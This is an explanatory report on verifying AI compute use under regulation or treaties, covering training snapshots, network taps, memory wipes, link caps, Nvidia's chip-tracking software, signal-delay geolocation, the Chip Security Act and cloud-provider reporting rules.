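An electricity meter leaves the number of operations uncertain because very different computations can draw the same power. A verifier could avoid this problem by checking the computation itself. The operator keeps a record of what the chips did, and the verifier re-runs parts of the work to see whether the results match. If the record is genuine, it shows the model, the data and the number format, from which the verifier can calculate the number of operations. The hard part is making sure that the record is genuine and complete.

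### Snapshots of a model in training

These proposals largely go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which describes a scheme for finding large training runs that break a rule. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the model parameters from the chip's memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short string of digits that would almost certainly be different if any of the data changed. The hash doesn't reveal the parameters, but only the true copy will match it later. The timing has to be random because otherwise the operator could swap in harmless parameters just before each snapshot.

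In a large run, each chip holds only part of the model, but that part contains millions of values that depend on all the training up to that point. The operator keeps a training record, which consists of the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints (complete copies of the model saved at regular intervals). To check the record, the verifier picks pairs of consecutive checkpoints. For each pair, it repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one. If the checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 segments, re-running 10 of them takes 1% of the original computation. If 5% of the segments were false, this would find at least one of them about 40% of the time.

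The re-running takes place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections, so the verifier never sees the data or the parameters.

### How many snapshots and inspections are enough

An operator could try to hide the snapshots from a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore examine a random sample of the operator's chips, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. In simplified form, Shavit's formula is

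chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − share of chips in the run × chance that such a chip has a usable snapshot)^(number of chips inspected)

Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and a rule forbids training runs of more than 10^25 operations. A snapshot taken before the run crosses that limit can't prove a violation, because the run could have stopped there. Suppose, then, that the run continues past the limit for another 10^25 operations over 30 days. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, which is Shavit's figure for an H100 at full speed, this takes 3,858 chips, or 3.9% of the operator's chips.

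| Average time between snapshots | Chips in the run with a usable snapshot | Chance of catching the run with 62 inspections | Inspections for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Nearly 100% | 91% | 59 |
| 10 days | 95% | 90% | 62 |
| 30 days | 63% | 78% | 94 |
| 100 days | 26% | 46% | 230 |

Taking snapshots more often than every ten days hardly helps, and each one interrupts the training. The size of the run matters much more. If the limit and the extra training were both 10^24 operations, 62 inspections would catch the run only 20% of the time. Low utilisation, which makes most other measurements harder, helps the verifier here. At 40% utilisation the run needs 9,645 chips, and 24 inspections are enough for a 90% chance of catching it.

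The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the operator's fleet if the size of the run stays the same. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

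### Forged training records

The calculation depends on the verifier reliably tracing a snapshot to its true training record. A dishonest operator could invent a harmless record that ends in the same parameters. The crudest forgery is to claim the snapshot shows a new model's random starting values. An operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from values that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, which the verifier can check.

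Better forgeries are harder to rule out because the verifier has to accept results that are only close to the recorded checkpoint. Even two runs with the same data gradually diverge, due to small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. Researchers have found ways to fool the original version of this check, which its inventors designed to prove who owns a model. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, since the operator knows the true record and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training.

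The operator could commit to its data and settings by handing over a hash of them before training starts, so that it couldn't later tailor them to a snapshot. But this doesn't obviously work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. Shavit left open how to design a secure and efficient check. Ansari's review of 20 proposed mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), still classes it as requiring research and development.

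Shavit's scheme also relies on the chip's firmware to take the snapshots. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and the firmware can't easily distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit therefore expects that some chips would have to be exempt, so the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Recording traffic instead of memory

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes a system for verifying an agreement between rival states. The system could work with existing hardware and is designed to avoid relying on the AI chips. It would collect evidence about every forward pass, because Cankaya thinks that total training compute, or the split between training and inference,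 reveals too little about whether an operator is following more specific rules, such as using only approved models or avoiding certain uses.

The system would work as follows:

1. The operator groups its chips into units, perhaps of a few hundred chips each, that can communicate with the outside only over monitored links.
2. Network taps on those links copy the traffic and compute a hash for each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
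3. The operator stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what it contains. It also recalculates the hashes to make sure that the taps aren't leaking anything else.
4. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching traffic to an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. These computers reconstruct the requests and answers, re-run the computation and check that it follows the rules. There are at least three sets of them, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party.
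6. If all three agree, a very short result goes to both sides.

An operator that can't supply the matching traffic fails the check outright. If a re-run gives a different result, an investigation follows, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the room.

The re-running can use ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer sends such a chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed output. A compromised chip then can't fake a match, because it has no access to the output it would have to match.

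Network taps are an established technology. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has yet tested whether a version that two hostile governments could both accept would withstand a determined opponent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a design in which processors from mutually distrusting parties check each other's hashes. The taps would also need a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch, but no version exists with its functions fixed in the circuitry, which would make it harder to subvert.

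The taps suit inference better than training. A unit of a few hundred chips can serve a model alone, so the monitored links carry mainly prompts, answers and files. In a large training run, the units would have to exchange gradients over those links at very high speed. The operator could enclose the whole training cluster in one unit, or the verifier could tap the fast links and record random samples. The second option depends on optical equipment that is still being tested.

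### What a random sample can rule out

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After 300 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the records are false, and after 3,000 checks, no more than 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the fleet.

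A small percentage of a large fleet can still be a lot of computation. If 0.1% of the chip time in a fleet of 200,000 H100s went to forbidden work for a year, at 40% utilisation in BF16, that would be 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold. The share of false records may also understate the share of computation, since one long request can take as many operations as thousands of short ones.

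Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. They let the operator show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the model or the data. But they are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At the chip's peak rate, the pass itself would take about 0.17 seconds. Only a sample of requests needs proof, however, and 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without failures would rule out a share of false requests above 0.028%.

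### Getting exactly the same answer

Re-running is most useful if an honest computation gives exactly the same result every time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of users in the batch.

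If the verifier tolerates small differences between the original and re-run results, an operator could hide information in them, but if it tolerates none, honest operators may fail. Cankaya argues that the operator can solve this by avoiding arithmetic whose order is unpredictable and recording the type of chip, the exact parameters and their format, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. With this record, the verifier can reproduce the order of the additions in software, even on different hardware.

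Cankaya demonstrated such an emulator for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but did not optimise it for speed. Verde instead obtained identical results on several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit arithmetic. Requiring 32-bit arithmetic would make everyday work much slower than it is with 16-bit. Emulation leaves most of the extra computation to the verifier, who re-runs only a sample. Neither result shows that exact re-running works for a frontier model spread over many chips, and the emulator covers inference, not training.

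### Work that leaves no record

Even a perfect re-run proves that the declared work produced the declared output, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

The earlier example of an H200 running a 70-billion-parameter model shows how large this gap can be. Suppose the operator declares one user with a 32,000-token conversation and 32 output tokens a second. All the records are genuine, and every re-run matches. But the chip could have produced 64 tokens a second, so half of its time is unaccounted for, along with 66 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to train a 3-billion-parameter model. If the chip trained in FP8 at 40% utilisation for the unaccounted half of an hour, it would perform 1.4 × 10^18 undeclared operations, about 55 times the declared number. If it instead served 13 such conversations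 at full speed, it would have only about 3 gigabytes of memory left. That would leave very little room for the data that hidden work would need, even though the arithmetic units would be 95% idle.

Cankaya therefore adds resource accounting. The verifier works out how much memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work needed, and compares this with what the hardware could have done in the time. Cankaya refers to work by others on this that is not yet published. An operator could defeat a simple version by claiming to use slower software than it really does. Since training frameworks can differ threefold in speed, this could hide two-thirds of the chip's time. The verifier would probably have to measure the speed of the declared software on the same type of chip.

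Hidden work is of little use if its results can't leave the unit. The taps record everything on the monitored links, and re-running should reveal any traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. The operator might still send data out by other routes, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping these leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, sending out a 4-billion-parameter model in BF16 would take two years. But the same channel could carry about 60 tokens of text a second, at two bytes per token, so this limit would do much more to stop hidden training than hidden inference.

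### Wiping memory

A verifier can also require the operator to overwrite all the memory in a unit from time to time. This destroys any hidden model or half-finished training run still there, so anything the chips need afterwards has to come in through the taps. Overwriting doesn't show what the chips did before.

To prove that the memory is full of new data, the operator fills it with values that the verifier can predict, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. The operator must not be able to recalculate a discarded value in time to answer. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes a method in which each value is a hash of earlier values, so recalculating a discarded value requires a long chain of hashes. Amodo assumed a time limit of one millisecond, in which its test processor could calculate 40,900 hashes, so it chose chains of at least 65,536.

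Amodo ran the whole procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and wiped an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured how quickly a machine with H200s could generate the values that fill the memory. With a single long chain structure, filling 130 gibibytes would have taken about 61 hours, because the method produces about 2,000 intermediate hashes for every value it keeps. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks sharply reduced the time. Scaling up those measurements, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or 3% of the tray's time if the operator wiped it daily.

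That estimate leaves out disks. One drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, so writing one terabyte took over an hour and a half. A GB200 tray with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours. The operator also has to wipe all devices at once, since it could otherwise move hidden data between them. Amodo expects that up to a gibibyte might remain unwiped because the operating system and drivers need it, which is enough space for about 500 million BF16 parameters.

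### Limiting the links

Re-running the work requires the operator to store and provide the content of its traffic. Measuring only the volume of traffic is much simpler and can help distinguish training from serving, because copies of a model exchange gradients during training but not when they serve different users.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-R1. The model's gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes in BF16, so sending and receiving them every 10 seconds requires about 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving the same model might write 10,000 tokens a second per chip, but at two bytes per token the group's output is only 1.4 megabytes a second.

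An agreement could cap this traffic as well as measure it. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed a "Fixed Set" of chips that could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with any others. According to Ansari, an idea that came out of a request for comment by the US export-control agency would limit communication outside the set to 1 gigabyte a second, a fiftieth of the speed of an H100's usual network card.

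Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a much lower limit, 1 megabyte a second, on two machines with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes. They conclude that the limit would stop a training run from finishing in a reasonable time without affecting inference. Training methods that need less communication reduce this difference in traffic, but the one they tried, DiLoCo, still produced bursts of at least 150 megabytes a second.

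There are several objections to such a cap:

- Loading a model can exceed it. A 70-billion-parameter model in BF16 would take 39 hours to load at 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare transfers or passing them through a server that the verifier trusts.
- Real services may need faster links than the test did. If prefill and decode ran in different groups, moving the cache for one 32,000-token conversation would take 87 minutes in the earlier example. Even the estimate for 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 is above the limit, so the cap would have to rise with the size of the group.
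- Training inside the group remains possible. At 40% utilisation in FP8, 72 Blackwell GPUs would need more than two years to reach 10^25 operations, but only 80 days to reach 10^24.
- Some kinds of training need little traffic. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, and some fine-tuning methods change only a small fraction of the parameters.
- The operator could falsify the readings, since the prototype ran as ordinary software on the operator's machines.

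The cap therefore works best against pre-training a large model across many groups of chips. It can't show which model a group is serving, so enforcing a rule about approved models would still require taps and re-running the work.

### Building the checks into new hardware

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose adding the checking equipment to AI accelerators themselves, an approach they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data that pass in or out. It can count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign statements about both. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

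In principle, this addresses the gap in the other proposals. Because everything the chip does passes through the guarantee processor, the processor's records could show that the chip did not perform certain work. The processor could also enforce rules in advance, for instance by halting work when there is no valid licence.

Cankaya and the FlexHEG researchers disagree mainly about whether rival states could trust the guarantee processor. Cankaya recommends that the field stop trying to build chips that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can insert a hidden flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without changing the visible circuit. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The FlexHEG researchers recommend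 open-source designs for the guarantee processor, but an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. They acknowledge that early versions "may need to compromise on security". The slowdown from inspecting all of a chip's traffic is also unknown.

A domestic regulator might accept that risk, since it has to deter companies rather than foreign intelligence services. For a treaty in the next few years, retrofitted taps look more realistic, because FlexHEG would not cover chips already in use.

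### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but not fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it is only a concept. The 20 mechanisms do not include network taps, exact re-running of inference or memory wiping.

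| Mechanism | What exists so far | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established practice in arms control | Currently deployable |
| Link caps outside the chip | Software test on four A100s | Near-term |
| Training records with re-run segments | Published methods, some of which researchers have defeated | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Designs | Requires R&D |
| Link caps built into chips | Proposals | Speculative |
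| Network taps with hashes | Commercial taps and early prototypes for AI clusters | Not rated |
| Exact re-running of inference | Emulator for one small model | Not rated |
| Memory wiping | Full test on a Raspberry Pi, speed tests with H200s | Not rated |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. For mechanisms built into chips, the review cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years until enough of the new chips are in use. The retrofitted parts could be ready sooner, but nobody has combined them into a working system, and one weak part could undermine the rest. For example, re-running the work exactly is of little use if data can bypass the taps.

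Taps and wipes can't cover a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Finding one depends on tracking chips or on people willing to report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers whistleblower programmes and includes personnel-based layers of verification alongside those on and off the chip.

In most of the tests so far, there was also no one seriously trying to cheat. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that an Amodo survey ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid, an AI verification company, has started an 18-month project in which one team builds verification systems and another tries to break them. The first design combines attestation by the processors with a network device that limits traffic and selects inference for random checks.

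## Tracking chips and reporting their use

Most methods of checking what AI chips do are still experimental, but Nvidia already sells chips with software that can report their location. Demand for such tracking comes mainly from export enforcement. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and some chips have reached China through buyers in other countries. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), US prosecutors allege that one intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They also allege that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

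Supporters of tracking argue that a tracking system can detect smuggling from a chip's location, without knowing what the chip calculates. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". How well a tag could do this depends on who controls the evidence of location.

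### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's tracking software is called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia offers it free to companies that own, operate or rent its data-centre chips, mainly as a maintenance tool for finding overheating, failing or idle machines. A small program, the agent, runs on each machine and streams readings to a cloud service operated by Nvidia. Customers can view the results and download reports on a web portal. The agent can't change any settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it sends.

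Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent reports, including each GPU's serial number, model and firmware version, and the machine's name and public IP address. The agent also repeatedly reports power draw, total energy, clock speeds, memory in use, traffic on the links and tensor activity.

These readings could reveal much more than location. Nvidia's service receives both inputs to Pedersen and colleagues' utilisation metric, tensor activity and clock speed, so it could estimate how busy the tensor cores are on every enrolled chip. The list also includes all nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, although their classifier needed them once a second. Converting tensor activity into a number of operations would still require knowing the number format.

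### A signed identity and an unsigned location

Fleet Intelligence checks a chip's identity by attestation, once a day or on demand:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia.
3. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values it expects for that firmware.
4. The customer sees whether the chip passed or failed.

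A replica server might fool an inspector who counts machines, but it would fail this check because it has no genuine chip to sign the answer. However, attestation works only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, the agent reports serial numbers without this signed check, so an operator who controls the machine could run an altered copy of the agent that reports false ones.

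The evidence of location is weaker, even on new chips. Fleet Intelligence groups machines by "compute zone", normally a site, but Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that the operator's own agent supplies this label. Nvidia's *Usage* says that the label is optional and that an administrator can overwrite it. A separate command removes the machine from the service.

The public IP address is harder to choose freely, but an operator can still disguise it. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls location checks based on IP addresses "easily spoofed via VPNs or proxies", services that pass traffic through another machine. The owner of smuggled chips in Shanghai could send the agent's traffic through a computer in Malaysia, and the chips would seem to be in Malaysia. A valid signature wouldn't expose this, because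 it covers the chip's configuration and not the route its messages took.

### Making the software compulsory abroad

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs pointed out that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips.

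On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. It also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing were unknown.

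According to the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is small by Nvidia's standards, since the company runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. The figure doesn't show how many of the enrolled chips are outside the United States or how many support attestation.

The requirement leaves out buyers that don't rent out chips, including shell companies that claim to want servers for their own use. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg investigation found Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. That customer was not necessarily a shell company, and the requirement would have covered it if it was a neocloud.

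Even so, compulsory enrolment could help expose missing chips. If a neocloud bought 1,000 chips and only 800 report, an auditor can ask to see the other 200 by serial number. The machines may be broken or not yet installed, but the operator should still be able to produce the chips. This works only if the auditor compares the enrolled chips with sales records and can trust the reported serial numbers, which again favours Blackwell over Hopper.

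It is less clear who would make that comparison. The telemetry goes to Nvidia's servers, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. The announcement describes customers using the tool for BIS audits, which wouldn't give BIS a continuous view of their chips.

### How far away a chip can be

Signal delay offers evidence of a chip's location that doesn't depend on an address or label. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server.

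Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal can have spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is at most

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

from the server. This is an upper limit. Cables don't run in straight lines, routers hold up the traffic, and the chip takes time to sign. Each of these makes the reply slower and the calculated limit larger than the true distance. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

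The table gives the limit for several round-trip times and what each would establish if the server were in Singapore. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shanghai is about 3,800 km from it.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, through fibre | What a server in Singapore can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | In Singapore or close to it |
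| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Not in Hainan or mainland China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Possibly in Hainan |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Possibly in Shanghai |

Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre. A verifier that can't rule out a radio link should therefore use 1,500 km as the limit for a 10 ms reply. That limit would still exclude Hainan and mainland China in this example.

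A slow reply can come from a nearby chip or a distant one. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km from a server in Singapore, could reply in about 3 ms over a direct fibre, but if congestion stretched the round trip to 40 ms, the delay would also be consistent with a chip in Shanghai. Repeating the test helps because the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. Using several servers also helps because the chip must be within the distance limit for each server.

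In some places, the server must be very close to the chip. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 ms to rule out China. Few networks are that fast except over short distances, and the time the chip takes to sign could take up all of that time. The verifier could subtract a typical signing time, but the distance limit would then be valid only if the chip didn't sign faster than expected. Each millisecond wrongly subtracted makes the limit 100 km too small.

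The chip itself must sign the reply to each random number. If ordinary software on the host machine can answer, an operator can put a small computer in Singapore, near the server, to reply for chips in Shanghai. If the signing key never leaves the chip, that computer would have to forward each number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, which takes at least 38 ms through fibre. An operator that extracted the key could still cheat, so the method depends on the chip's security.

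According to Exame, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with the company's servers. The published list of data that Fleet Intelligence collects doesn't include this delay. Nvidia may calculate it on its servers rather than in the agent, but until the company explains its method, outsiders can't judge whether it would detect a relay.

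### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of tracking by law. The *Chip Security Act* was introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the bill as introduced would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report violations, such as someone disabling the tracking.

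The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* (2025). Under the bill's three main provisions, as listed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Commerce Department would require location verification, chip makers would report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards.

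The technical details were still open in June, when the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published an amendment by Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendment calls for advice from specialists in firmware, hardware security and privacy, and for a report to Congress within 210 days of enactment. It also calls for mechanisms that are "operationally effective" and "scalable", but nobody has yet shown that locating chips by signal delay is either across a large fleet.

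The Chip Security Act then became part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that Senate managers planned to include the Act, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version contained it by November. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed agreed to keep it in the final package, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland. The Act was not yet law at that point because Congress had not passed the package.

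Eastland describes the final bill as requiring a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the law uses similar wording, Nvidia might satisfy it with its existing Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors inventory, even if that software can't prove where a chip is. A requirement for location verification alone would probably call for something like signed replies to nearby servers. The Commerce Department would have to decide how reliable the chosen mechanism must be.

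### Objections to tracking

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly technically infeasible, according to Eastland. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia is making its tracking software compulsory for some customers. It still applies to strict location requirements, since nobody has published a large test in which operators tried to fake their chips' location.

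Privacy is a more lasting concern. The agent reports how many chips a customer has and how busy they are, though it doesn't read the customer's models or data. These figures are commercially valuable, and they go to the company that sells the chips. A tool that sent BIS only signed identities and distance limits would reveal much less and would be enough for export enforcement.

Chinese authorities fear that tracking functions could give the United States a hidden way into the chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning. Nvidia denies that its GPUs contain hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Operators elsewhere also face a security risk, because a central service holds the addresses and software versions of many data centres, which an attacker could use to find machines with known weaknesses.

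Nvidia says the agent normally uses less than 1% of the machine's processor time and less than 500 megabytes of memory. Building and protecting a worldwide set of servers to measure delays would cost more than running the agent, as would following up every chip that stops reporting. But for operators that already use similar maintenance software, cost seems the weakest of these objections.

Remote rental is the more serious gap. A chip can stay in its approved data centre in Malaysia and pass every identity and location check while a company in China rents all of its computing time. Tracking identifies the operator that enrolled the machine, which helps establish who is responsible for the chip, but it doesn't identify the customer using it.

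### Rules for rented chips

BIS's remote-access rule addresses this gap by making customers' identities part of export control. It sets a limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese companies, and also restricts their foreign subsidiaries and companies from certain other countries. The rule can apply to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts serving such a customer on that scale would need authorisation even if it bought the chips for another purpose.

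The rule relies on cloud companies' customer records rather than chip readings. Exporters are supposed to keep evidence of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of a restricted company, which makes it harder to use a go-between.

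Measuring capacity instead of operations is practical for cloud companies because they can calculate the TPP they rent to a customer from the number and type of chips in the contract, without knowing the chips' utilisation or the number format. The figure is the same whether the customer trains a model, serves one or leaves the chips idle.

The legal basis is less settled. BIS previously advised that its regulations didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would provide a clearer basis for controlling remote access.

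The Remote Access Security Act was still a proposal in November 2026. It isn't one of the three chip bills that Eastland lists in the defence package, but the AI Overwatch Act is, and it includes provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia says it supports legislation to authorise the remote-access rules. If Congress doesn't pass the Remote Access Security Act before a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

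### What a cloud provider can report

The idea of using cloud companies to help regulate AI is older than these export rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud companies could keep records for regulators, verify what customers do and enforce rules by refusing service. It proposed estimating how much compute a customer used, and whether the customer was training a model or running one, from information that these companies largely already have.

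Billing gives a provider a reliable record of chip-hours. The provider also knows the type of chips, how many the customer used at once and how they are connected, so it can tell whether the cluster could support a large training run. It may collect power draw and other telemetry as well, though a customer who rents whole machines with administrator rights could switch off monitoring software running on them. The provider doesn't normally know the model's size, the number of tokens or the number format, so it can't calculate the number of model operations.

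A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days has 720,000 chip-hours. At their BF16 peak, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, but at 20 to 50% utilisation they would perform between 0.5 and 1.3 × 10^24. The same utilisation in FP8 would double that total. Counters could narrow the range if the provider can trust them, and telemetry classifiers might show whether the chips were used for training. The provider still couldn't separate out the work that legal thresholds exclude.

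To catch every run above 10^25 operations, a provider could assume that chips always run at their peak rate and report any customer that might have reached that total. For H100s, that would take about 2.8 million chip-hours in BF16 or 1.4 million in FP8. The provider can't be sure which format the customer used, so it would need to use the lower figure. But a company that rents 160 H100s continuously reaches that figure within a year, even if it only serves a small model to its users. A report would therefore give reason to ask the customer questions, but it wouldn't be evidence of a large training run.

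### Training runs split between providers

Even a trigger this low can miss a run that the developer spreads over several providers. At 40% utilisation in BF16, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours. The table covers the case where the developer divides these hours equally among the providers and each provider applies the trigger separately.

| Number of providers | Chip-hours each provider sees | Reported at 2.8 million | Reported at 1.4 million |
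|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.8 million | No | Yes |
| 6 | 1.2 million | No | No |

Slow links make it difficult to train at six sites at once, but a developer can avoid most of this problem by using the providers one after another. It could pre-train the model with one, continue training with another and do reinforcement learning with a third, moving only the saved model each time. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes in BF16, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 18 minutes. If the developer also saved the optimizer's running averages, the file would be several times larger but still easy to move in a day.

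The export rule has a similar weakness. It adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers would stay below 12 million TPP at each but have access to 33 million in total. If it ran one job across all three, the sites might count as linked, but the providers might not know about one another.

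A regulator could find such cases by collecting reports from all providers and adding them up by customer. The reporting trigger would have to be much lower than the legal threshold. With a trigger of 500,000 chip-hours, for instance, the developer in the table would need at least 15 providers to avoid being reported, but every customer renting 58 or more H100s for a year would appear in the reports. Providers would also have to identify each customer's ultimate owner, since a developer could rent through several subsidiaries. Such reporting would give the regulator commercial information about many companies that never train a large model, so the case for it depends on how likely developers are to split their runs.

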